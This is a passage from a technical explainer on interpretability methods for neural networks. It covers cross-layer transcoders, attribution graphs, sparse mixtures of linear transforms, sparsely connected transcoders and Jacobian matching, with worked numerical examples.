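| 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Zhuo and colleagues) | 1.2 million | 360 | 27.1% |

The two groups may normalise the error slightly differently, and the CLTs differ in size, so we can't tell from the table which method is better. But the table does show that the reconstructions still miss a large share of the MLP outputs on models of practical interest.

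CLTs also take a lot of compute to train because the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers, reaching 666 for a 36-layer model. Zhuo and colleagues' CLT has about 94 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as the model it is trained on. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT on an H100 graphics processor would take about 210 hours for Gemma 2 2B with 2 million features, and about 3,844 hours for the 9B model with 5 million. They found CLTs at least as good as separate transcoders for the same training compute, since a CLT needs fewer features. McDougall and colleagues nevertheless released CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

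### The local replacement model

Replacing all the MLP blocks with a CLT gives a replacement model, which can run on any prompt but makes errors that build up from layer to layer. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues construct a local replacement model that has no error on that prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt. Record every attention weight, every divisor in a normalisation layer and every MLP output y^ℓ.
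2. Replace each MLP block with the CLT's prediction ŷ^ℓ.
3. Add the error y^ℓ − ŷ^ℓ to each prediction as a constant vector.
4. Hold the attention weights and the divisors at their recorded values.

The same recipe works with a separate transcoder for each layer, as in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

With the attention weights fixed, an attention block only applies linear maps and adds the results. Normalisation is also linear once its divisors are fixed, so the only nonlinear steps left are the features' activation functions. The input to each activation function is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens' initial vectors and the error vectors.

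An attribution graph has a node for each of these items and for each likely output token. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation times a virtual weight:

A = aₛ wₛₜ

wₛₜ = Σ (dₛ^ℓ)ᵀ J▼ eₜ

The sum runs over the layers ℓ that s writes to before t reads the stream. J▼ is a frozen Jacobian, written here to map backwards from the target to the source, and it treats the attention weights, the divisors and the MLP outputs as constants. Golden's frozen Jacobians differentiate through part of each MLP block, but this one leaves the blocks out entirely because the features already represent them. The remaining paths run along the residual stream, where the weights are fixed apart from the divisors, and through attention heads, where they depend on the prompt's attention weights. One backward pass from a target gives all the edges into it, so the compute needed for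 a graph grows in proportion to the number of active features.

### A path with numbers

Take a stream with two dimensions, a single token position and two MLP blocks, and ignore attention and normalisation. The token's initial vector is (2, 0). The surrogate has one feature per layer, both with ReLU and each writing only to its own layer:

| Feature | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
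| A, first layer | (1, 0) | (0, 1.5) |
| B, second layer | (−0.5, 1) | (2, 0) |

Feature A has activation 2, so the surrogate predicts an output of (0, 3) for the first block. Suppose the true output is (−0.4, 3.2). The error vector is then (−0.4, 0.2), and adding the true output to the stream gives (1.6, 3.2).

The input to feature B is −0.5 × 1.6 + 3.2 = 2.4. It splits into three edges:

- The initial vector contributes −0.5 × 2 = −1.
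- Feature A contributes its activation times the virtual weight, 2 × 1.5 = 3.
- The error vector contributes 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

With activation 2.4, B predicts (4.8, 0) for the second block. Suppose the true output is (5, 0.2). The score of the output token is the first coordinate of the final stream, 1.6 + 5 = 6.6. The edges into this score are 2 from the initial vector, 4.8 from B, −0.4 from the first error and 0.2 from the second, which add up to 6.6. Feature A has no direct edge to the score because its decoder vector is zero in that coordinate, so it affects the score only through B.

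For small changes, each unit of A raises the score by 1.5 × 2 = 3. Switching A off lowers the score by 4.8, to 1.8, because the input to B falls to −0.6 and B switches off too. Extrapolating from the effect of small changes would predict a drop of 6.

### Why the match is guaranteed

The local replacement model gives 6.6 on this prompt because step 3 adds back whatever the surrogate got wrong. Without the error vectors, feature B would have activation 2 and the score would be 6. Even if both features were removed, the score would still be 6.6, because the error vectors would equal the true MLP outputs. Exact agreement on the studied prompt therefore shows that the researcher calculated and added the error vectors correctly, but not whether the features resemble the model's own computation.

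Adding back the error also doesn't correct the transcoder's Jacobian. The earlier surrogate g is a transcoder with one feature. Adding back its error at (1, 2) corrects its output from 2 to 3, but its Jacobian remains [2, 0] instead of [1, 1].

One can calculate from the graph itself how much of the output the surrogate leaves unexplained. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, rescale those into each node to sum to 1, and trace all paths back from the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the tokens' initial vectors rather than at error nodes. In the example, it is 0.86. The completeness score gives partial credit by measuring how much of each important node's direct input comes from sources other than error nodes. On one typical prompt, the 18-layer model's largest CLT scored 0.61 for replacement and 0.80 for completeness, while separate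 transcoders scored 0.37 and 0.78. Zhuo and colleagues report 0.617 and 0.902 for their CLT on Qwen3-8B-Base. These scores reveal missing features, but a surrogate with no error and the wrong mechanism would score 1 on both.

### What the graphs leave out

The uncorrected replacement model is a harder test, since its errors affect the output. The 50% agreement mentioned earlier for the 18-layer model came from the largest CLT. Smaller CLTs and separate transcoders agreed with the original model less often.

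Even an accurate graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. By default, they keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, and the share of behavior explained falls by about 20%. On one acronym prompt, a lenient threshold gave 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87, while the default gave 55 nodes and 0.70. The loss is measured in influence, so a model containing only the remaining nodes wouldn't necessarily be right 80% of the time. Influence is computed from absolute values, so two strong inputs count as important even if they cancel.

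The method fails on some prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a model's refusal of a malware request written in scrambled capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't follow the refusal back to its source. Freezing attention causes a different failure. A model that has read about "Aunt Sally" will complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the interesting part, which is why the model attended to that word.

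### The same method in an image generator

Mazur and colleagues tested whether transcoders can replace MLP blocks outside language models, using FLUX.1[schnell], which turns random noise into an image in four steps. Its first 19 blocks keep text and image in separate streams, each with its own MLP, and the next 38 process both together. They trained 32 transcoders, one for each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. Training six took about ten hours on one H100. The transcoders left 4–30% of the variance unexplained for the image stream and 0.1–1.1% for the text stream.

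They then replaced all 32 MLP blocks at once, without error vectors, and generated images for 512 prompts. The new and original models' final internal representations of the image had an average cosine similarity of 0.784. The images kept their composition, object placement and style, and differed mainly in textures, small objects and sharp edges. So the errors didn't ruin the images, even after 16 blocks and four steps. However, the other 41 blocks ran unchanged and may have corrected some of the errors. A cosine of 0.784 is also hard to judge without knowing how similar two unrelated images generated from the same noise would be.

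With error vectors added and the nonlinear parts frozen at one step, the similarity was between 0.985 and 1.000. Rounding errors caused the small shortfall, and later steps amplify them if the replacement happens early. The graphs from this nearly perfect copy were much less complete. In a pruned graph, earlier features supplied 46% of the explained quantity for features in the image stream, and errors, including those from cutting the search short, supplied 30%. For features in the text stream, earlier features supplied 84%.

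### Interference among global weights

A graph describes one prompt. The fixed weights dᵢ · eⱼ should make it possible to describe all prompts at once, but interference makes this difficult. Millions of features share a stream with a few thousand dimensions, so their vectors overlap, and almost every pair has a nonzero weight. In 1,000 dimensions, two random vectors of length 1 have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.03. Among a million random vectors, the largest dot product with any given one will be about 0.15. A feature therefore has many sizeable connections that come only from this overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, write that they studied graphs of single prompts mainly to avoid this problem.

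Many of these connections never affect the model, because the two features are never active together. In the 18-layer model, this was true of a significant proportion of even the very largest positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile, in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight from feature i to feature j by a measure of joint activity:

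TWERA = (E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]) · (dᵢ · eⱼ)

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. For a feature that promotes the names of games, ranking connections by TWERA brought up many more related features. But some very small weights also received high scores, so the scores depend heavily on activation statistics. *Circuit Insights* (2025) objects that they therefore depend on the dataset and no longer describe the weights alone. TWERA also handles inhibition poorly. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their connection gets a score of zero.

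Narrowing the domain works better. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 two-digit additions, and most of the remaining connections made sense. For instance, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 feeds features for sums that end in 5.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* demonstrates interference in a trained one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and a transcoder in place of its MLP block. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" promotes the output token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. The paper scores weights by their average effect on the output distribution and by whether removing them raises or lowers the loss. A weight's size is a poor guide to either score, because helpful and harmful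 weights occur at every size.

Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. Writing out every connection had turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights, so even the larger cut leaves about 50 million, which is still far from a short description.

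## Choosing a surrogate with a richer or more strictly sparse structure

Each transcoder feature reads from one direction and writes to one direction, so a few active features can't match the Jacobian of a block that transforms many directions at once. Interference also gives almost every pair of features a nonzero weight, which makes the fixed connections hard to interpret. Researchers have responded by letting each unit compute more or by limiting which units can affect one another.

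### Units that apply a linear transformation

Lindsey and colleagues replace an MLP block with a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT):

f(x) = Σ φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The sum runs over the transforms t. The gate φ(eₜ·x − bₜ) is zero for most transforms at any token. When it is nonzero, the transform multiplies the whole input x by the matrix UₜVₜ, scales the result by the gate, and adds it to the output. Vₜ reduces x to r numbers and Uₜ expands them back to the width of the stream, so the matrix has rank r. During training, a penalty on each gate, scaled by the size of its matrix, keeps the number of active transforms small.

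Addition shows why gated low-rank transforms might suit a model better than features do. Lindsey and colleagues found that transcoders learn a lookup table for addition, with features for facts such as "6 + 9 ends in 5". But other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically. Suppose a model stores the digit n as a point on a circle, at an angle of 36n degrees. Adding 6 then rotates the point by 216 degrees, whatever n is. Ten transforms of rank 2, each with a gate for one value of the second digit, cover all 100 pairs of digits, whereas a lookup table needs a feature for every pair.

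A transform of rank r has about as many parameters as r transcoder features, so for a fixed number of parameters, lower ranks allow more transforms. The best allocation that Lindsey and colleagues found uses ranks of 512, 256, 128, 64 and 32, with twice as many transforms at each successive rank. Each rank therefore gets the same share of the parameters, and the average rank is about 83. This mixture outperformed transforms of a single rank with the same total number of parameters.

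Lindsey and colleagues compared MOLTs with transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, matching the number of parameters. MOLTs had a much lower mean squared error at the same L0. Even the smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much compute, the largest of which had about 10 million features. Those transcoders had about 32 times as many parameters as the smallest MOLTs, because each fourfold increase in compute doubled both the parameters and the training steps. The transcoders had almost stopped improving at that scale, though Lindsey and colleagues say poor tuning may be the reason.

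Comparing at equal L0 favors MOLTs, because an active transform is much larger than an active feature. In a stream of 1,000 dimensions, a feature consists of about 2,000 numbers, while a transform of rank 512 consists of about a million. The result shows that MOLTs use parameters and compute efficiently, but not that they give a shorter description of what happens at one token.

### Jacobian alignment and rank

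Lindsey and colleagues also compared Jacobians, using the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing* instead of Haiku. At equal L0, MOLTs had substantially higher Jacobian alignment with the original block than transcoders did. They attribute the difference to the limit on the transcoder's rank. With ten active features, a transcoder's Jacobian has rank at most 10, while ten active transforms of average rank can give a MOLT's Jacobian a rank of about 830. If the true Jacobian had 1,000 equal singular values, the best possible alignment would be 0.1 for the transcoder and 0.91 for the MOLT.

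The transcoders' alignment also got worse as they grew, while the MOLTs' alignment was more stable. The rank limit depends on the number of active features, not the total number, so it doesn't explain this decline. Narrow lookup features may be part of the cause. In the circle example, moving the input slightly from 9 towards 0 should rotate the output from 5 towards 6. A lookup feature for 6 + 9 always writes in the direction of 5, so it can become stronger or weaker but can't rotate its output. Larger transcoders have room for more of these features, which lower their error without capturing how the output changes with the input.

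Other evidence suggests that rank is only part of the problem. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed the rank ceiling for transcoders on three Gemma 3 models, and in late layers the transcoders fell well short of it. The original neurons, limited to the same number of active units, came much closer.

MOLTs may also do well because they resemble the blocks they replace. A gated neuron's activation is σ(gᵢ)uᵢ, so each neuron is a transform of rank 1 whose gate is σ(gᵢ). A gated MLP block is therefore a mixture of linear transforms, except that most of its gates are nonzero.

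### Sharing parameters between the transforms

Giving every transform its own full-rank matrix would take far too many parameters. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, keep full rank by having the transforms share most of their parameters. Their Mixture of Decoders (MxD) first computes a dense vector z of hidden activations, with as many entries as the original block has neurons. It then applies a few active transforms, which they call experts:

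MxD(x) = Σ aₙWₙz, where Wₙ = diag(cₙ)D

The weights aₙ are zero for all but K experts. Every expert uses the same matrix D and differs only in its vector cₙ, which rescales the coordinates of the output. If cₙ has no zero entries, Wₙ has the same rank as D. For one layer of Llama 3.2 3B, 86,015 experts with separate matrices would need 2.16 trillion parameters, whereas the MxD has 604 million in total.

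Oldfield and colleagues trained 108 sparse layers, including the baselines, on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.2 3B. In the main comparison, replacing an MLP block with an MxD raised next-token loss less than replacing it with a transcoder or skip transcoder, for every number of active units tested. The MxDs had no more parameters than the alternatives. With the fewest active units, their normalised error was up to ten times smaller than that of transcoders. The MxDs also did better when the modified model had to reproduce the original's continuations word for word.

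Much of this accuracy probably comes from the MxD's dense part, which is no easier to interpret than the original neurons. Since D is the same for every expert, the output is Dz with each coordinate multiplied by the matching coordinate of Σ aₙcₙ. An MxD is thus a dense MLP block of the original size whose output the experts rescale. If one expert were always active with weight 1 and left every coordinate unchanged, the rest of the MxD could copy the original block exactly, and the MxD would explain nothing. Trained MxDs do develop an expert that is active on nearly every token, although varying K during training largely prevents this with little loss of accuracy. On Llama 3.2 3B, gating the dense part like the original block cut the error almost tenfold compared with leaving it ungated.

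Oldfield and colleagues treat accurate reconstruction as some evidence of faithfulness, but comparing Jacobians would be more direct. They also tested whether full rank matters by training another kind of mixture at several ranks, and its accuracy fell with the rank. All the experts in that mixture share one set of output directions, so a low rank confines the whole layer's output to a few dimensions. Each MOLT transform has its own output directions, so the experiment doesn't show that low rank would harm MOLTs in the same way. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that low rank helps interpretation by giving each transform a narrower role, but they have not settled which design is better.

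### Does the original block have this structure?

A surrogate built from sparse experts is more convincing if there is a reason why sparse experts can approximate the original block well. In *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM*, Boix-Adsera (2025) trained small networks to imitate the middle MLP blocks of Pythia-70m, Pythia-410m and Gemma 3 270M. Some were ordinary MLPs, and others combined a small, always-active MLP with 10,000 or 100,000 single-neuron experts, only a few of which were active at a time. On the two larger models, the sparse networks sometimes matched the accuracy of an ordinary MLP with eight times as many active neurons.

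The advantage vanished when Boix-Adsera replaced the inputs with normally distributed vectors that had the same mean and covariance. The sparse structure therefore depends on the block's inputs as well as its weights. For example, if every input vector lies along one of d axes, a sparse mixture can copy it with a single active expert, because each expert can specialise in one axis. An ordinary MLP needs at least d neurons to do the same. Boix-Adsera proves that if the inputs point in all directions, a sparse mixture needs at least d/2 active neurons to copy them accurately, unless it has an enormous number of possible combinations of experts.

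This supports using different computations for different inputs. It is less informative about MOLTs in particular, since one-neuron experts are closer to transcoder features than to rank-512 transforms. It also gives a reason to distrust a sparse surrogate after an intervention that pushes the activations far from those in the training data.

Building the experts into the model removes the need for a surrogate, and with it the question of faithfulness. *Sparsely Gated Tiny Linear Experts* describes transformer layers that select a few linear neurons from a large pool for each token. In a small case study, these experts formed meaningful clusters and affected factual recall. But this approach doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

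### Reading a transform

Researchers can work out when a transform is active by looking at the text that activates it, as they do for a transcoder feature. Lindsey and colleagues found transforms for full stops and for Spanish text, and judged the conditions that activate transforms about as interpretable as those that activate features. MxD experts were competitive with transcoder features in detecting known concepts, such as the topic of a news article, and in steering the model's text towards a recognisable theme. They were slightly worse at detecting facts about people from their surnames.

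The effect of a MOLT transform is harder to interpret than that of a transcoder feature, because the transform's output direction depends on the input. A transcoder feature always writes in the same direction, so a researcher can check which output words that direction promotes. To describe a transform, one needs SAEs before and after the block, and must measure how strongly the transform connects each input feature to each output feature. With 32,000 features on each side, that gives about a billion connections per transform. Lindsey and colleagues looked at the strongest pairs and found them difficult to interpret, probably because of interference.

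They had more success with single prompts. In an attribution graph with SAE features as nodes, they labelled each edge with the transforms that carried it. Some transforms performed recognisable computations, but many edges ran through transforms that respond to words such as "is" or "Assistant". In one case, a "France" transform connected a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature, which adds little to the explanation. The graphs were also more unwieldy than those for transcoders.

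The hope is that a few common transforms could combine with many features to explain concepts too rare to have features of their own. Lindsey and colleagues proposed looking for such combinations in the SAEs' reconstruction errors but had not yet tried it.

### Three meanings of "sparse"

A low L0 means that few units are active, but it doesn't measure how many inputs affect each output. Researchers also call a surrogate or a set of coordinates sparse if the Jacobian has few large entries at each input, or if there are only a few connections, whatever the input. The table shows a 3 × 3 Jacobian of each kind at two inputs, with semicolons between the rows.

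| What is sparse | Jacobian at one input | Jacobian at another input |
|---|---|---|
| Active units | [1 2 1; 1 2 1; 2 4 2] | [2 −2 4; 1 −1 2; 1 −1 2] |
| Large entries at each input | [2 0 0; 0 −1 0; 0 0 3] | [0 1 0; 0 0 2; −2 0 0] |
| Connections for all inputs | [2 0 0; 0 0 −1; 0 3 0] | [2 0 0; 0 0 0; 0 3 0] |

A transcoder is sparse in that few of its features are active at each input. If only one is active, a 3×3 Jacobian has rank 1, but all nine entries can be nonzero. A MOLT with one active transform has the same L0, but its Jacobian could be [1 2 0; 3 1 1; 0 2 1], which has rank 3 and takes more numbers to describe.

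Jacobian SAEs aim for few large Jacobian entries at each data point. In the middle row, each output depends on one input variable at a time, but that variable changes between data points. A third data point could use the three cells that are still empty, so over a whole dataset every output may depend on every input variable.

In the bottom row, the permitted connections are the same for every input. The second output is off at the second input, which removes its connection there, but no input can create a new one. Finding what could ever affect the first output therefore requires checking only one entry. This is the strictest of the three requirements on how units are connected. It implies that few entries are nonzero at each input, but the reverse isn't true.

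### Fixing the permitted connections

A simple way to get fixed sparse connections is to penalise the weights between features during training. One attempt used a transcoder trained with an L1 penalty on the weights from its features to those of an SAE on the block's output. The results were poor, and the transcoder's features were often polysemantic.

Sparsely connected CLTs learn which connections to allow. Each layer has a CLT for the MLP output and an SAE for the attention output. For an earlier set of features u and a later set d, the matrix V = W_enc W_dec contains the virtual weights from u to d, with corrections for attention and for the layers that each CLT feature writes to. A binary mask M of the same shape as V has a 1 for each permitted connection and a 0 everywhere else.

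Training runs the features in two ways. In the ordinary pass, they read the original model's activations, as in any CLT. In the sparse pass, they read only the permitted contributions from earlier features:

ã_d = σ(Σ (M ⊙ V) ã_u)

Here ã_u and ã_d are the feature activations in the sparse pass, and the sum runs over all earlier sets u. The sparse pass applies the formula layer by layer, starting from the tokens' initial vectors, which every feature may read in full. Besides these vectors, it takes only the attention weights and normalisation divisors from the original model.

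A mask of zeros and ones isn't differentiable, so training gives each connection a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.51 counts as 1 when the model runs and a score of 0.49 counts as 0, but the backward pass uses the score itself as the multiplier. Small updates can therefore move a connection across the threshold. The loss has four terms: the reconstruction errors of the two passes, a penalty for disagreement between them, and a penalty on the number of connections.

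The ordinary pass provides a cleaner signal early in training, because errors in the sparse pass build up from layer to layer. It also makes the sparse pass less likely to produce the right outputs through a different computation. But both passes are versions of the surrogate, so even when they agree, both can skip steps that the original model goes through.

This design removes much of the interference that makes virtual weights hard to read, because training provides no incentive to keep a connection between two features that are never active together. It also keeps negative weights, so, unlike TWERA, it can show that one feature always switches another off.

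The only results so far are modest and come from Pythia-70m. Allowing more connections lowered the reconstruction error, as expected, but the error remained high. In a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature, some features had clear meanings, such as function definitions in code or capitalised words after "of" (a feature with 169 connections). At least one feature examined had no visible pattern. The method's developer doubted that these connections revealed more than the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAEs would, and expected a clear gain only below about 20 connections per feature.

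Many features died, meaning they were never active in a sample of about a million tokens. The dictionaries were only eight times as wide as the residual stream, so one that loses more than seven eighths of its features has fewer live features than the stream has dimensions. Similar numbers died in ordinary SAEs and CLTs trained for comparison, which suggests a general training problem. Even more features died in the sparse pass, so the mask may have made the problem worse.

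Compounding errors are harder to attribute to poor training, because the sparse pass leaves out the error vectors that a local replacement model adds back. Its errors therefore build up even if the mask permits every connection, which explains why the error stopped falling as the number of connections grew. Adding the error vectors back would help, but it might lead the surrogate to leave important information in them.

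The masks also take up a lot of memory. A mask between two sets of a million features each would have a trillion entries, and the number of pairs of sets grows with the square of the number of layers. One proposed remedy is to use statistics on which features are active together to pick about 1,000 candidate connections for each feature, and learn a mask only for those.

Feature splitting may be the most basic obstacle. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats, a later feature that responds to animals needs a connection to each one, which can mean hundreds of connections. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, make broad features such as "animal" more likely. But a model may use both the broad direction and the specific ones, and a dictionary that includes both can count the same part of an activation twice. The lookup table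 for addition similarly splits one operation into many features. A MOLT can represent that operation with a single transform, while a limit on connections penalizes the splitting.

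## Testing whether a surrogate works by the same mechanism

A typical surrogate is trained to produce accurate outputs with few active units. Olah built a small example in which these two goals together push a transcoder towards the wrong mechanism. He presents the work as preliminary and with low confidence, but the main calculation is easy to check by hand.

### A feature that memorises one input

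The component in Olah's example takes the absolute value of each coordinate. A ReLU block can do this exactly with two neurons per coordinate:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most of the training inputs are random, with each coordinate either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. In a fixed share of inputs, x is the same point p, whose first three coordinates are 1 and whose other coordinates are 0. The other coordinates don't matter below, so we write p = (1, 1, 1).

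A faithful transcoder has three active features at p, namely ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₃), and together they output (1, 1, 1). A single feature can do the same:

p ReLU(p·x − 2)

Since p·p = 3, this feature has activation 1 at p and outputs p. But its Jacobian there is ppᵀ, a matrix of ones, while the true Jacobian is the identity, because each output depends only on its own input. The alignment of the two is 3/(√3 · 3), or about 0.58. The difference shows up as soon as one coordinate changes:

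| Input | True output | Output of the memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

With only one active feature, the surrogate's Jacobian has rank at most 1, so it can't score above √(1/3) ≈ 0.58 here. Correcting the Jacobian takes more active features, which the sparsity penalty discourages.

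### When training produces such features

Without the repeated point, Olah's transcoder learned almost exactly the two ReLU features per coordinate. When p made up 5% of the inputs, a memorising feature appeared. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates also rotated until they were off at p, since otherwise they would have added a second (1, 1, 1) to the output. Such a rotation can cause errors at other inputs. For example, a feature that reads along (1, −0.6, −0.6) and writes to the first coordinate is off at p and correct at (1, 0, 0), but at (1, 1, 0) it outputs 0.4 instead of 1.

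To detect memorisation, Olah measures the length of a feature's output at p along the direction of p, then subtracts the largest of the output's first three coordinates, counting negative results as zero. The memorising feature scores √3 − 1, or 0.73. ReLU(x₁) scores 0 because its output's length along p, 0.58, is less than its first coordinate, 1.

Olah varied how often p appeared and how strongly the loss penalised active features, and found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of the two. This makes sense because memorising p lowers the loss by the reduction in penalty on each input that equals p, multiplied by the share of such inputs. Memorising p lowers its penalty from 3 to 1 if the penalty counts active features, and from 3 to 1.73 if it is an L1 penalty with decoder vectors of length 1. Olah used a tanh penalty because L1 produced duplicate features.

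A feature that responds to a single text can be correct. Language models very likely memorise some texts, and a faithful surrogate should have features for those. The feature for p is wrong because the absolute value function treats p like any other input. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to compare the surrogate with the original component near the text.

### Jacobian matching

Olah's proposed remedy is to add the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

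‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

The argument for using Jacobians assumes that a network's mechanism is in its weights. Weights are hard to compare directly because reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, doesn't change what a ReLU block computes. These changes don't affect the Jacobian either, and the way it varies across inputs also shows which neurons are active together.

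Writing out both matrices for every training token would take far too much compute, but the random vectors that serve to estimate alignment provide a shortcut here too. For such a vector v,

E‖J_MLP v − J_TC v‖² = ‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

because the products of different entries of v average to zero. Each token then needs only one Jacobian-vector product for the block and one for the transcoder. In the example, the difference between the true Jacobian and that of the memorising feature has zeros on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, so the penalty is 6. Suppose each entry of v is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A quarter of the time all three entries have the same sign, and the squared length on the left is 12. The rest of the time it is 4, so the average is 6.

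With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared from Olah's transcoder, but the features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

Jacobian matching is older than transcoders. *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) used it in distillation, where one network learns to imitate another, and showed that it is equivalent to distillation with noisy inputs. If the noise in each coordinate has a small variance s², the expected squared error on noisy inputs is roughly the ordinary squared error plus s²‖J_MLP − J_TC‖². A practitioner could therefore get a similar effect by training the transcoder on noisy inputs, using the original block's outputs on those inputs as targets.

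The penalty's gradient cannot directly switch on a feature that is off, because the slope of a ReLU feature is always 0 or 1. It can only change the weights of features that are already on. If only the memorising feature is on at p, the penalty can weaken or reshape it, but the missing features can be switched back on only by training on the resulting error in the output.

No one appears to have published a trial of Jacobian matching on a transcoder for a language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, still lists it only as a proposed solution. Lindsey and colleagues evaluated finished surrogates by comparing Jacobians, but did not train on the comparison. The toy result may not carry over, because the absolute value function has an exact solution with only three active features at p. A transcoder with 50 active features may be unable to match the Jacobian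 of a real MLP block closely, in which case the penalty would force a trade-off with output accuracy.

### How a surrogate can game the penalty

A transcoder can lower the Jacobian penalty with features that have large weights and very negative offsets. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so they add little to an L1 penalty. Olah compares this weakness of the method to gradient masking, a problem in adversarial attack research in which networks learn to manipulate their own gradients.

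For example, ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) has the same slope at p as ReLU(x₁), but its activation is 0.01 instead of 1, so its L1 penalty is a hundred times smaller. Multiplying its input weight and offset by ten would give a slope of 10 with an activation of only 0.1. Both versions switch off when x₁ falls to 0.99. If x₁ falls from 1 to 0.9, the output of ReLU(x₁) therefore falls by 0.1, but that of ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) falls by only 0.01. Testing with larger steps as well as derivatives would reveal this difference.

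According to Olah, the tanh penalty helps significantly, because it penalizes barely active features relatively more than L1 does. But tanh is almost linear near zero, so some of the loophole remains. With a penalty of tanh(4a) on activation a, a feature with activation 0.01 is penalized about 4% as much as one with activation 1, compared with 1% under L1. TopK should be stricter, since even a very weak feature takes up one of the k places.

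Olah also suggests penalising the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector. This penalty takes almost no compute. It would be the same for ReLU(x₁ − 0.99) as for ReLU(x₁), and it would be 3 for the memorising feature, the same as the total for the three true features. Olah did not report a test of this penalty.

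### Why a perfect match may be the wrong goal

Olah doesn't want a surrogate to match the original network's Jacobian perfectly if that network uses superposition. Suppose one feature is active, and the network spreads it over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. Olah would expect the Jacobian to have one large singular value for the active feature and nine small ones for the other features. The small ones are a side effect of storing many features in few neurons, so Olah thinks the surrogate shouldn't model them.

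This makes a measured alignment harder to interpret. If the large singular value is 1 and the nine small ones are 0.2 each, a surrogate that captures the large one perfectly and misses the small ones has an alignment of 0.86. If the small ones are 0.5 each, the same surrogate scores 0.55. So the alignment of about 0.3 that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured for a trained transcoder doesn't show how much of the shortfall from 1 is due to a wrong mechanism.

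The small singular values are also real properties of the component. Moving the input along one of those nine directions changes the original block's output but not the surrogate's. This difference matters only if such movements occur in ordinary text or in the planned interventions. Olah offers an intuition about what the singular values should look like, but no way to decide which of them to ignore.

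### A language model with known units

Nobody knows the correct features of a real language model in advance. To get around this, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small five-layer language model and trained it on simple children's stories. Each MLP block has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active contribute to the output at any token, so the block's output is a sum of eight known vectors. The neurons are also much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model.

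Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle block, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. For each true neuron, they found the learned feature whose output vector was closest to the neuron's. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE. Random vectors of this size would score about 0.24, so in this model, at least, the transcoder's features partly match the true neurons. The transcoder also did better than the SAE when they changed the number of active features or the method of selecting them. They conclude that learning a block's input-output function recovers its real units better than reconstructing its output does.

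But the same result shows that accurate outputs are weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The transcoder left only about 1% of the output variance unexplained, and it had exactly the same form as the block, so it could have copied every neuron. Yet the average cosine was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. This average gives rare neurons the same weight as common ones, so much of the mismatch may be in neurons that seldom affect the output.

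### A skipped step in a cross-layer transcoder

Olah points out that a transcoder for a single layer is limited in how far it can diverge from the original network, because it has to predict the true result after every nonlinear step. Similarly, two sorting algorithms that had to agree on the contents of memory after each step would probably be the same algorithm. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) loosen this constraint because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of later ones.

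Lange and colleagues, in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), show what can go wrong, using a network whose weights they set by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first MLP layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

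If a and b differ, one of e and f is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The same holds for c and d with g and h. The second layer has one neuron:

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

The value i is 1 only if both XORs, e and g, are true. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), e and g are 1, so i is 1. For (1, −1, 1, 1), only e is 1, so i is 0. Every input, intermediate value and output has its own direction in the residual stream, so they don't overlap.

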